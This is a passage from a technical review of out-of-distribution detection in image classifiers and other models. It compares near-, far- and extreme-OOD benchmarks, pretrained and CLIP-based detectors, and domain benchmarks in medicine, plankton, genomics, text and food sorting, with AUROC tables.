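The evidence so far concerns detectors meant to find new classes, but some users also need to detect unfamiliar appearance, which far-OOD tests help measure. Medical systems may have to reject any unfamiliar image, and a food classifier should reject a selfie whether the detector responds to the face or the lack of food. Ahmed and Courville criticise far-OOD tests but still see some value in them as a preliminary reliability check and as a way to find odd failures, such as the one with generative models.

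A far-OOD score supports using a detector in a real system only if the test images resemble what that system will receive. Lee and colleagues consider it "essentially impossible" for a self-driving car to encounter medical or satellite images, so a high score on them would be of little interest. The car is much more likely to encounter an unfamiliar type of vehicle. SVHN and Textures contain ordinary, undamaged photographs, so good results on them don't show that a detector will notice a broken sensor. Someone who wants to reject damaged images should test on damaged images and count them as OOD. Full-spectrum detection requires the opposite answer for an image such as a blurry photo of a dog, so no detector can do well at both.

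A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers can test a detector on failure detection, where it should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. For example, it should accept a blurry photo of a dog only if the classifier labels it "dog". New classes always count as failures because the classifier has no correct label for them. Yang and colleagues ran this test too, and MSP beat all the newer detectors on every dataset pair. With ImageNet-OOD as the source of new classes, MSP scored 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for Max-Logit.

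This is surprising at first, since Max-Logit was slightly better at finding the new classes. Yang and colleagues compared how the two detectors ranked the images and found almost no difference for the new classes, but Max-Logit gave higher scores to ImageNet-1K images that the classifier had labelled wrongly. This helps in an ordinary OOD test, where those images count as ID, but it lets more wrong answers reach the user.

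Neither a far-OOD score nor a failure-detection score is enough to show that a detector can discover species, spot an invasive animal on a wildlife camera or recognise a new disease. That requires a test with new classes that resemble the known ones and appear in similar images.

### Appearance cues in near-OOD datasets

Near-OOD datasets have fewer of these cues, but they still have some. CIFAR-100 is the best case. The smoothness score is close to chance at telling it from CIFAR-10, but a detector might use other cues that nobody has measured.

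NINCO and Tiny ImageNet don't share a source with their ID datasets the way SSB-hard and CIFAR-100 do. Yang and colleagues warn that NINCO and OpenImage-O may therefore contain hidden differences in appearance. OpenOOD's results for ImageNet-1K are consistent with this concern. ASH's AUROC is only 0.8 points higher than MSP's on SSB-hard, but 3.5 points higher on NINCO and 8 to 15 points higher on the far-OOD datasets. Contamination reduces the difference on SSB-hard, but correcting for it with the earlier formula raises the difference only to about 1.4 points. The datasets also contain different classes, so their sources may not fully explain these results.

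Even two classes from one dataset can differ in ways unrelated to the objects. Ahmed and Courville point out that people often photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand, because the snakes are small, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. If the ringneck snake is the held-out class, a detector could flag its images because they contain a hand. Holding out each class in turn makes any one such coincidence less important, but a detector could still rely on the hand when ringneck snakes are held out.

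## Does the distinction hold for models pretrained on very large datasets?

Most of the detectors discussed so far run on classifiers trained only on their ID dataset. In practice, people often take a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images and fine-tune it on their own classes. This pretraining can greatly improve near-OOD detection, but it also makes it harder to say which classes are new to the model.

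Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 96%. The best earlier result was about 85%. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take a vision transformer (ViT) that has learned to classify the images of ImageNet-21K.
2. Fine-tune the whole network on the CIFAR-100 training images.
3. Score each test image by the Mahalanobis distance of its feature vector.

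The detector uses no CIFAR-10 images, so its only extra information comes from pretraining. The test was repeated with other networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, including BiT, which is a ResNet, and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor a transformer's attention layers.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, small | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
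| BiT, large | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

Pretraining on a large dataset is not enough by itself to beat the earlier record, since the small BiT network scores below it. Classification accuracy doesn't explain the differences in detection either. The large BiT network classifies CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain ViT, but its AUROC is five points lower.

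Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of both datasets. They reached an AUROC of 95.9% over 3,780 images. The fair comparison is with the ViT's 98.5% when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, because they had to remember only ten ID classes. However, they could only select an image or leave it, while a detector gives each image a graded score, which is an advantage in AUROC.

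Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. The CIFAR-10 images that the CIFAR-100 detector scored as most in-distribution included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Both CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class contain many vans. The overlap between "truck" and "pickup truck" also matters more when CIFAR-10 is the out-of-distribution dataset, because trucks make up a tenth of its images.

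### Near and far after pretraining

Pretraining helps with far-OOD images too. The table compares the AUROC of MSP on OpenOOD's ResNet-18, trained only on CIFAR-100, with Fort and colleagues' results for the combined ViT and ResNet.

| OOD dataset, with CIFAR-100 as ID | ResNet-18 | Pretrained ViT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 13.6 points |
| Places365 (far) | 79.2% | 88.4% | 9.2 points |
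| SVHN (far) | 78.4% | 97.2% | 18.8 points |
| Textures (far) | 77.3% | 96.3% | 19.0 points |

All four datasets are about equally hard for the ResNet-18. After pretraining, digits and textures are clearly easier than CIFAR-10, as their far-OOD label suggests, but the scenes in Places365 are harder. Mahalanobis distance gives the same order, with scores of 94.0% on Places365 and 96.2% on CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues point out that Places365 was already among the difficult datasets by Winkens and colleagues' confusion measure.

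The Mahalanobis detector still makes many mistakes with an AUROC of 96.2%. When it is set to reject 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also wrongly rejects 18.7% of CIFAR-100 images.

### Giving the detector examples or names

Fort and colleagues also tested a detector that had seen a few images of the unknown classes. They trained a linear classifier on the ViT's features with 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each CIFAR-10 class. The score is the total probability of the ID classes:

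S(x) = Σ pₖ(x), over all k ∈ Y_ID

If the classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.75 for "horse", a CIFAR-10 class, and 0.25 for "cattle", a CIFAR-100 class, the score is 0.25 and the detector will probably reject the image. With one labelled image per CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC rose to 98.7%, and with ten it reached 99.5%. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 first, the AUROC was 88.7% with one image per class and 95.7% with ten.

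This is a much easier problem than ordinary outlier exposure, because the detector learns what the test classes look like. It can also learn how the two datasets' labels distinguish a van from a bus. OpenOOD v1.5 would not allow this setup. The result is still useful to a team that regularly retrains its model and adds each new kind of outlier as it appears.

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, can be used for OOD detection with only the names of the classes. It turns images and texts into vectors and measures how similar they are. Fort and colleagues compared each image with the names of all 110 classes, applied softmax to the similarities, and added up the probabilities of the ID names. They did not train CLIP on either dataset.

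| ID dataset | OOD dataset | AUROC with ID names only | AUROC with OOD names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.1% | 99.7% |

For SVHN, the only added name was "number". The names must describe the unknown classes, since adding phrases such as "the opposite of" a CIFAR-100 class gave only 61.4% on CIFAR-10. Someone who runs a wildlife camera could list the animals likely to pass it, but nobody can list undiscovered species.

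### Has the model already seen the "unknown" classes?

ImageNet-21K contains cats, dogs, ships and trucks, and probably the rest of CIFAR-10's classes. A ViT pretrained on it has therefore learned what ships look like before it is tested on rejecting them as OOD for CIFAR-100. SSB-hard's images come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that collection may even have trained on the test images. Establishing which classes appear in CLIP's 400 million training captions would be very hard.

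Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers as models trained on ID images, and note CLIP and DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, as exceptions. The objection depends on which of two things "out-of-distribution" means:

- The class is missing from the task's label list, or y ∉ Y_ID. This is the definition that the benchmarks use.
- The class is missing from everything the model has learned from, or y ∉ Y_seen, where Y_seen includes the classes in the pretraining data.

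For a classifier trained only on ID images, the classes seen in training (Y_seen) are almost the same as the ID classes (Y_ID), apart from stray objects in the background. Pretraining on a very large dataset makes Y_seen much larger than Y_ID, so whether some claims hold depends on whether "OOD" means outside Y_ID or outside Y_seen.

| Claim | Outside the label list | Outside all training data |
|---|---|---|
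| A fine-tuned ViT detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 96% | Holds | Untested, because pretraining probably covered these classes |
| Ten labelled outliers per class raise this to over 99% | Holds for outliers the user has already collected | Fails, because the detector trained on these classes |
| CLIP reaches about 95% when given the outlier names | Holds if the user can name the outliers | Untested, because the captions probably covered these classes |

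The first meaning is enough for many uses. A food classifier, for example, should reject a selfie whether or not its network was trained on faces. But someone who wants a model to detect a new species or disease needs evidence under the second meaning, which a high score from a pretrained model doesn't provide.

It is unclear how much the exposure contributes. Fort and colleagues tested a ViT that another team had pretrained on images without their labels. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, it reached an AUROC of 88.8%. A ViT pretrained with labels reached 93.1% when they stopped its fine-tuning early so that both had an accuracy of about 89%. Class labels may therefore account for about four points, although the two networks also had different pretraining objectives. The ViT pretrained without labels was still trained on the images, so this comparison doesn't measure the full effect of exposure.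 A more direct test would be to remove CIFAR-10's classes from ImageNet-21K, pretrain again and measure how far the AUROC falls.

Seeing a class in pretraining may not guarantee that a detector will catch it either. ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, but the best detector in the NINCO tests, which used a pretrained ViT, missed almost all the fur seals.

### Detecting unknown classes with unrelated words

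Several detectors use CLIP without knowing the names of the unknown classes. The simplest, MCM, applies MSP to CLIP's similarities with the ID names. NegLabel adds a large set of other words, called negative texts, to give unfamiliar images something else to match. Let A be the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the ID names, where τ is a constant, and B the same sum over the negative texts. The score is:

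S(x) = A / (A + B)

If A is 6 and B is 2, the score is 0.75 and the image looks familiar. If A is 2 and B is 6, the score is 0.25.

NegLabel chooses words whose text vectors are far from those of the ID names. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that CLIP's training compares images with texts but never texts with each other, so a word can be far from an ID name but close to the ID images. In their example, "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, matches a picture of a triceratops better than "triceratops" does, so the detector rejects an ID image.

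Their method, InterNeg, chooses words by comparing them with images:

1. For each ID class, average CLIP's vectors for 16 training images.
2. Measure the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between this average and the class name. This is the class's base distance.
3. Go through the words in WordNet and keep those that are farther from every class's average image than that class's own name is.
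4. Add up how far each remaining word exceeds the base distances, and use the 2,000 words with the highest totals. (For CIFAR, they use 70,000.)
5. During testing, turn images that score below 0.35 into artificial text vectors. Add these to the negative texts if they also pass the check in step 3, keeping at most 2,000.

The table shows average AUROCs on OpenOOD's groups for ImageNet-1K. AdaNeg, like InterNeg, learns from test images that it confidently rejects.

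| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% | 24.7 points |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% | 19.7 points |
| AdaNeg | 76.7% | 96.4% | 19.7 points |
| InterNeg | 82.2% | 96.7% | 14.5 points |

The gap has narrowed among these detectors, but InterNeg's near-OOD score of 82.2% only matches that of ASH with AugMix on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. InterNeg's score also varied from 81.5% to 82.6% when Xu and colleagues changed the order of the test images. CLIP's very large training set therefore gives it no clear advantage in near-OOD detection.

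Fine-tuning on the ID classes may matter more. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, InterNeg scores 84.2% and Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT scores 96.2%. On NINCO, when each detector accepts 95% of ID images, InterNeg accepts 60.9% of OOD images, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's best detector, which uses a pretrained ViT, accepts 27.5%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the networks and pretraining data differ and Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged over classes.

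The choice of words may also limit near-OOD detection. Steps 3 and 4 favour words that are unlike every ID class. If "cat" is an ID class, "leopard" is less likely to be chosen than "gravel", although "leopard" would be more useful for detecting leopards. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation, since NegLabel beats MCM by almost 14 points on far-OOD but is slightly worse on near-OOD. On ImageNet-1K, however, NegLabel improves near-OOD more than far-OOD, so the explanation can't be complete.

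InterNeg uses labelled ID images and learns from the images it is tested on, although Xu and colleagues call it "zero-shot" because it leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Most of its improvement comes from the test images. On the four datasets from *MOS*, choosing better words raised NegLabel's AUROC from 94.2% to 94.6%, and adding the vectors from test images raised it to 97.4%. InterNeg would lose this second gain if it had to judge a single image on its own.

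Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, aim specifically at near-OOD data, such as flowers of new species for a flower classifier. They start from versions of CLIP that replace the words "a photo of a" with a prompt learned from a few ID images per class. Let s(x, Pᵢ) be the similarity between an image and the prompt followed by class name i, and s(x, V) the similarity with the prompt alone. Their score is:

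CLS(x) = maxᵢ s(x, Pᵢ) − β s(x, V)

The second term measures how much the image resembles the ID data in general, much like the term that relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts. Suppose an unusual rose and a flower of a new species both have a highest class similarity of 0.28, but their similarities with the prompt alone are 0.18 and 0.24. With β = 0.5, the rose scores 0.19 and the new flower 0.16, so a threshold can separate them. Jung and colleagues set β using only ID images. The largest gain they report in near-OOD AUROC, across 13 datasets and eight ways of learning the prompt, is 11.67 points.

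### Which dataset pairs still separate detectors?

Some papers on CLIP-based detectors use a much smaller near-OOD test. The paper that introduced MCM also introduced ImageNet-10, whose classes imitate CIFAR-10's, and ImageNet-20, which has 20 classes similar to those in ImageNet-10. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this pair to test MM-OOD in *Vision Also You Need*. MM-OOD prompts a multimodal language model with a typical image of each ID class to name other things that look similar, such as a grey wolf for a husky. CLIP then uses these as the names of likely outliers.

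| Detector | ImageNet-10 as ID | ImageNet-20 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| MCM | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| MM-OOD | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| CLIP with the true outlier names | 99.8% | 99.9% |

With ImageNet-10 as the ID dataset, MCM is only 1.2 points behind a detector that is given the right answers, so there is little room to show an improvement. On OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K, MCM scores 60.1%. Both tests are labeled "near-OOD", but a score on the smaller one is a poor guide to performance with 1,000 ID classes.

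MM-OOD users also have to choose a procedure based on whether they expect near-OOD or far-OOD data. In the far-OOD procedure, an image generator first creates a possible outlier. If users don't know which kind to expect, Xu and colleagues suggest using half of the names from each procedure.

InterNeg's separate AUROCs for OpenOOD's datasets show where room remains:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
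|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 91.8%, Tiny ImageNet 98.5% | MNIST 100.0%, SVHN 100.0%, Textures 99.6%, Places365 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 84.2%, Tiny ImageNet 86.7% | MNIST 100.0%, SVHN 99.4%, Textures 96.8%, Places365 89.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard 80.2%, NINCO 84.2% | iNaturalist 99.7%, Textures 96.7%, OpenImage-O 93.7% |

The benchmarks that pair either CIFAR dataset with MNIST or SVHN, or ImageNet-1K with iNaturalist, are effectively saturated. Researchers can still use them to identify a weak detector, but not to rank the strongest ones. For instance, AdaNeg and InterNeg are only 0.03 points apart on CIFAR-10's far-OOD group.

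The near-OOD datasets leave more room for improvement, except for Tiny ImageNet against CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is still useful for comparing detectors that don't fine-tune CLIP, but less so for fine-tuned models, which have about four points left to gain. The overlapping classes make some of those points unattainable.

Scores on SSB-hard are harder to interpret because some of its images show ID objects. The earlier contamination formula gives a perfect detector a score of only about 79%, but InterNeg scores 80.2%. InterNeg must therefore be rejecting some of the images that show ID objects, and we can't tell how much of the remaining 20-point gap to 100% reflects real mistakes. NINCO gives a clearer comparison because its images were checked by hand.

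### Models without a list of classes

CLIP-based detectors still need a list of ID classes. Large vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer free-form questions about images, so they have no such list to define which images are OOD. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmarks for these models stop using unseen classes to define OOD images. Lin and colleagues argue that the range of concepts these models learn has no clear boundary, and that nobody can verify that a class is new to a model when its developers keep the training data private.

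They instead count a familiar object as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form. To find such cases, they take labelled objects from everyday photographs and street scenes, and use CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each label matches its image. Each model flags an object if its label scores very low or if another label scores higher. Objects that both models flag form the hard set, and those that only one flags form the simple set. People then check a sample.

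The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether an object is in the image. Each object has two questions with opposite answers, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary objects | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |

All three models do much worse on the objects Lin and colleagues selected, though newer models may do better. But the objects include common things such as cars and pedestrians, so they are not OOD under either earlier meaning. The questions also measure whether a model recognises an object, not whether it can tell that something is unfamiliar.

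Selecting images with CLIP and BLIP-2 creates a bias like the one in ImageNet-O, and some of the tested models also use CLIP to process images. Lin and colleagues checked for this bias by replacing one or both of the scoring models, which changed the accuracy of four tested models by at most 2.2 points. The selected objects are therefore hard for more than one family of models, which supports sorting them by difficulty. But an object can be hard to recognise because it is small or partly hidden, even if the model's training data contained thousands like it.

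## Does the distinction carry over beyond everyday photographs?

Researchers in medicine, ecology and genomics also divide unfamiliar inputs into near and far. They can often base the division on a diagnosis, a species or a date of discovery, and can describe the consequences of a mistake. But near-OOD data are not always harder to detect in these fields, and detectors that do well on photographs may do badly on these fields' data.

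### Medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, extend OpenOOD to medicine with three benchmarks built from 14 datasets:

| ID dataset | Classifier's task | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Recognise dividing cells in stained tumour tissue | Tissue from other cancers, in people and dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| PhaKIR | Recognise instruments in gallbladder operations | Other instruments, in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney operations | Bowel polyps and cataract operations |
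| OASIS-3 | Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in MRI brain scans | MRI scans showing strokes or tumours, and CT scans of the OASIS-3 subjects | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

Near-OOD images mostly show a different disease, instrument or species, while far-OOD images come from another part of the body or another medical application. The CT scans are an exception because they show people with the same two diagnoses as the MRI scans, so they would be ID under the label-set definition. Gutbrod and colleagues call them near-OOD because they expect a classifier trained on MRI to be unreliable on them. For example, CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly than MRI does. The MIDOG groups don't fit the label-set definition either, since the classifier has a correct label for a dividing cell even when it comes from a dog's tumour.

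Near-OOD here therefore includes images with a familiar label that the classifier may get wrong. This suits a hospital, where accepting such an image could lead to a misdiagnosis, and Gutbrod and colleagues rank detectors by their near-OOD scores for this reason. They also want a detector to flag images of familiar classes taken through surgical smoke or with a different scanner, whereas full-spectrum detection requires it to accept them.

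They tested 24 post-hoc detectors. The table shows the AUROCs of four of them.

| Detector | MIDOG near | MIDOG far | PhaKIR near | PhaKIR far | OASIS-3 near | OASIS-3 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 62.7% | 84.8% | 81.1% | 55.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| SCALE | 55.7% | 82.0% | 39.0% | 46.8% | 84.3% | 98.2% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 80.9% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 53.5% | 78.5% |

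Rankings from ImageNet-1K do not predict these results well. MSP beats ViM by almost four points on OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K, but ViM averages 80.7% over the three medical near-OOD groups, while MSP averages 53.2%, close to chance. SCALE, one of the best detectors on ImageNet-1K, averages 59.7% on the medical groups.

Detectors that use features generally did better than those that use only logits or probabilities, because the classifiers were often more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. When the PhaKIR classifier labelled images "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for ID images and 94% for images of unfamiliar robotic instruments used in pig operations. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that medical images vary less than photographs and have fewer classes, which may make ID features more compact and distances more informative.

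On PhaKIR, 19 of the 24 detectors did worse on far-OOD than on near-OOD. One reason is that the classifier has a "no instrument" class, and it was more confident in that label for images of bowel polyps than for ID images. The label is arguably correct, since the polyp images contain no surgical instruments, and a class defined by what is absent can include almost any far-OOD image.

MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, has the highest average near-OOD score, 96.1%. It uses OOD images to decide how much weight each layer gets, which gives it an advantage. It also seems to respond mainly to appearance. On MIDOG, it detected tissue from another species, scanner and institution almost perfectly, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution.

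### Plankton

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, divide 92 classes of images from Daya Bay in China into three groups:

- The 54 ID classes are common plankton that matter for monitoring, such as jellyfish, which can clog the cooling system of a nuclear power plant.
- The 26 near-OOD classes are related organisms that are rarer or less important to monitor, including some larvae.
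- The 12 far-OOD classes are mostly bubbles, body fragments and other particles.

Most of the near-OOD images differ from the far-OOD ones in being biological, but which organisms are ID depends partly on practical importance. Fish eggs are biological but are in the far-OOD group because they count as noise for this task. A second far-OOD group contains seven ordinary datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

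Han and colleagues tested 22 detectors on networks trained only on the ID classes. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Bubbles and particles | Ordinary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| MSP | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| Energy | 94.7% | 87.5% | 94.1% |

ViM does best overall. Of the 22 detectors, 16 score higher on near-OOD data than on bubbles and particles, although some of the differences are tiny. MSP is also worse at rejecting ordinary photographs and digits than at rejecting unfamiliar plankton.

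These scores are probably optimistic, because Han and colleagues tried up to nine networks with each detector and reported the best result. They chose separately for near-OOD and far-OOD, so a detector's two scores may come from different networks. These separate choices don't explain MSP's reversal. Its highest average over the two far-OOD groups with any network was 90.6%, so the network that scored 94.4% on near-OOD can't have scored above 90.6% on far-OOD.

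Monitoring stations want to keep nearly all the important plankton, even if some unwanted images get through. Suppose 1,000 images contain 100 ID plankton and 900 bubbles and particles. If ViM accepts 95 of the plankton, it also accepts about 124 unwanted images. Accepting 99 would raise that number to about 410, so someone would have to sort through about 286 more unwanted images to find four more plankton. The extra work could be worthwhile if those four might be jellyfish heading for a cooling system.

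### Bacteria

Genomics offers a near-OOD test without cameras or backgrounds. Fort and colleagues used an existing benchmark in which a classifier reads 250 letters of DNA and names one of ten classes of bacteria. The benchmark's designers divided the classes by date of discovery:

| Classes | Date of discovery | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Before 2011 | ID |
| 60 | 2011 to 2016 | OOD data for validation |
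| 60 | After 2016 | OOD data for the test |

The test classes are near-OOD because they are also bacteria, and their sequences have the same length and use the same four letters, A, C, G and T. The split resembles real use, since a classifier trained in 2011 would later encounter bacteria that were unknown when it was trained. In a real sample, 60% to 80% of the sequences may come from unknown classes.

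The best earlier AUROC was 66%, from MSP on a convolutional network. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer by hiding 15% of the letters and having it predict them, then fine-tuned it on the ten ID classes. On this transformer, Mahalanobis distance reached 77% and MSP reached 74%, so 3 of the 11 points gained come from the change of score.

Pretraining used unlabelled sequences from both the training and validation data, so the transformer had probably seen some OOD classes. But the 60 test classes were not among them, so the 77% result is evidence that the detector can recognise classes missing from all its training data. Fort and colleagues' CIFAR results can't provide that evidence. The result is also much lower than the 96% they reached on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

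With ten labelled sequences from each test class, the AUROC rose to about 86%. As in the image experiments, adding labelled examples helps only with bacteria outside the training classes that someone has already collected and identified.

The date of discovery doesn't show how similar two bacteria are, so Fort and colleagues also measured each test class's genetic distance from the closest ID class by comparing how often short DNA sequences occur in their genomes. They expected more distant classes to be easier to detect. With the convolutional network, genetic distance explained about 12% of the variation in AUROC between classes for MSP and none for Mahalanobis distance. The relationship was stronger with the pretrained transformer. Genetic closeness therefore makes detection harder only to the extent that the network's features reflect it.

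### Text

A bank's chatbot might recognise requests to check a balance or report a lost card. A request to raise a credit limit would be near-OOD if the chatbot had no class for it, because it is a new intent within the same domain. A question about the weather would be far-OOD.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) makes a related distinction between semantic shift and background shift, which changes features such as topic or style that don't determine the label. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, a language model's likelihood for a text was better at detecting background shift, and classifier confidence was better at detecting semantic shift. A test using only sentences from another domain could therefore favour a detector that is worse at finding new intents.

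### Food on a sorting machine

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) introduces a dataset built specifically for OOD detection. It has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, all taken by an industrial sorting machine as small objects fall past a blue background. Experts in food sorting, agriculture and waste recycling helped develop the classes. Some are very similar, such as 12 types of wheat that a non-expert might not be able to tell apart. Most of the grain came directly from suppliers or plant breeders, and the team photographed one class at a time, so the labels don't depend on someone recognising each grain by eye.

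The benchmark has four ID tasks, ranging from one with seven classes of almond to one with 324 classes of food. For each task, near-OOD means the other food classes, far-OOD means non-food objects such as glass and stones, and extreme-OOD means ordinary photographs from datasets such as ImageNet and Places365. Another group contains synthetic images.

The near-OOD group is broad. For the wheat classifier, it includes coffee and sweets as well as rye and barley. Unlike SVHN for CIFAR-10, the far-OOD objects share the ID data's camera and background, so a detector can't use either to identify them.

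In food sorting, missing a far-OOD object may be more harmful than missing a near-OOD one. A grain of rye among wheat lowers the quality of the product, but a piece of glass could injure someone. A near-OOD score alone would not measure how often the machine misses glass.

### Extreme-OOD across three fields

In September 2026, the same team (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger) compared detectors on photographs, medical images and sorted objects in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. They kept the existing near-OOD and far-OOD groups and added extreme-OOD groups to OpenOOD and OpenMIBOOD, with images from unrelated fields, such as tumour tissue for a CIFAR classifier. The labels still depend on the benchmark, since MNIST is far-OOD for CIFAR but extreme-OOD for ImageNet-1K.

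They tested 22 existing detectors and their own, PRISM, which works in four steps:

1. Average the network's features within each of several layers, from early to late, and rescale each layer's result to the same length.
2. Join these into one long vector and find the 512 directions in which the training images vary most.
3. For a new image, measure the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions, and the size of the residual outside them.
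4. Multiply the two numbers. A large product suggests that the image is OOD.

Like ViM, PRISM uses a residual, but it draws on earlier layers and doesn't use logits. The table compares it with MSP and Mahalanobis++, which is Müller and Hein's rescaled Mahalanobis distance. Each cell gives the AUROCs for near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD, in that order.

| ID data | MSP | Mahalanobis++ | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
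| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.9 / 77.5% | 74.1 / 83.3 / 84.2% | 74.1 / 88.5 / 97.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | 72.5 / 81.5 / 79.8% | 80.9 / 92.3 / 96.4% | 76.1 / 94.3 / 99.5% |
| MIDOG | 55.9 / 80.9 / 55.9% | 63.1 / 94.9 / 84.2% | 76.2 / 99.9 / 99.8% |
| PhaKIR | 50.1 / 32.5 / 37.3% | 56.5 / 66.6 / 92.0% | 85.4 / 92.5 / 100.0% |
| ICONIC-444, average of four tasks | 72.9 / 74.9 / 71.5% | 90.5 / 97.9 / 100.0% | 91.5 / 98.2 / 100.0% |

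Extreme-OOD images are not always the easiest to detect. MSP does worse on them than on far-OOD images in four of the five rows, and the energy score sometimes does even worse. With ImageNet-1K as ID and MNIST as OOD, the energy score's AUROC on a ResNet-50 is 16.5%, which means it usually rates a handwritten digit as more in-distribution than an ImageNet photograph. On a Swin-T, its AUROC is 77.1%, so the problem depends heavily on the network.

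No detector does best in every group and field. PRISM comes closest, with an overall average of 93.9%, compared with 89.1% for Mahalanobis++ and 70.8% for MSP. But its near-OOD score is six points below MSP's on CIFAR-100 and almost five points below Mahalanobis++'s on ImageNet-1K. This weakness is only partly reflected in the overall average, because near-OOD counts for a third of it. Krumpl and colleagues designed both PRISM and one of the three benchmarks, and chose the extreme-OOD groups they added, so an independent comparison would be useful.

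Other detectors vary even more between fields. GRAM, which compares correlations between features, has the highest average on ICONIC-444, at 97.6%, but averages only 75.1% on the medical benchmarks. MDSEns averages 98.4% on the medical benchmarks after using OOD images to set its weights, but 54.4% on ImageNet-1K.

One reason is that the most useful layers differ between fields. When Krumpl and colleagues used OOD images to choose each layer's weight, early layers received the most weight for MIDOG, middle layers for PhaKIR and late layers for ImageNet-1K. Even SSB-hard and NINCO, the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K, led to different weights. Early layers respond more to simple features such as edges and colours, which can reveal a different scanner but may be little help in detecting whether an ordinary photograph shows a new class. This may be why PRISM does well on far-OOD images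 for CIFAR-100 but poorly on near-OOD ones. BBAS showed the same pattern when Yahiaoui and colleagues added earlier layers.
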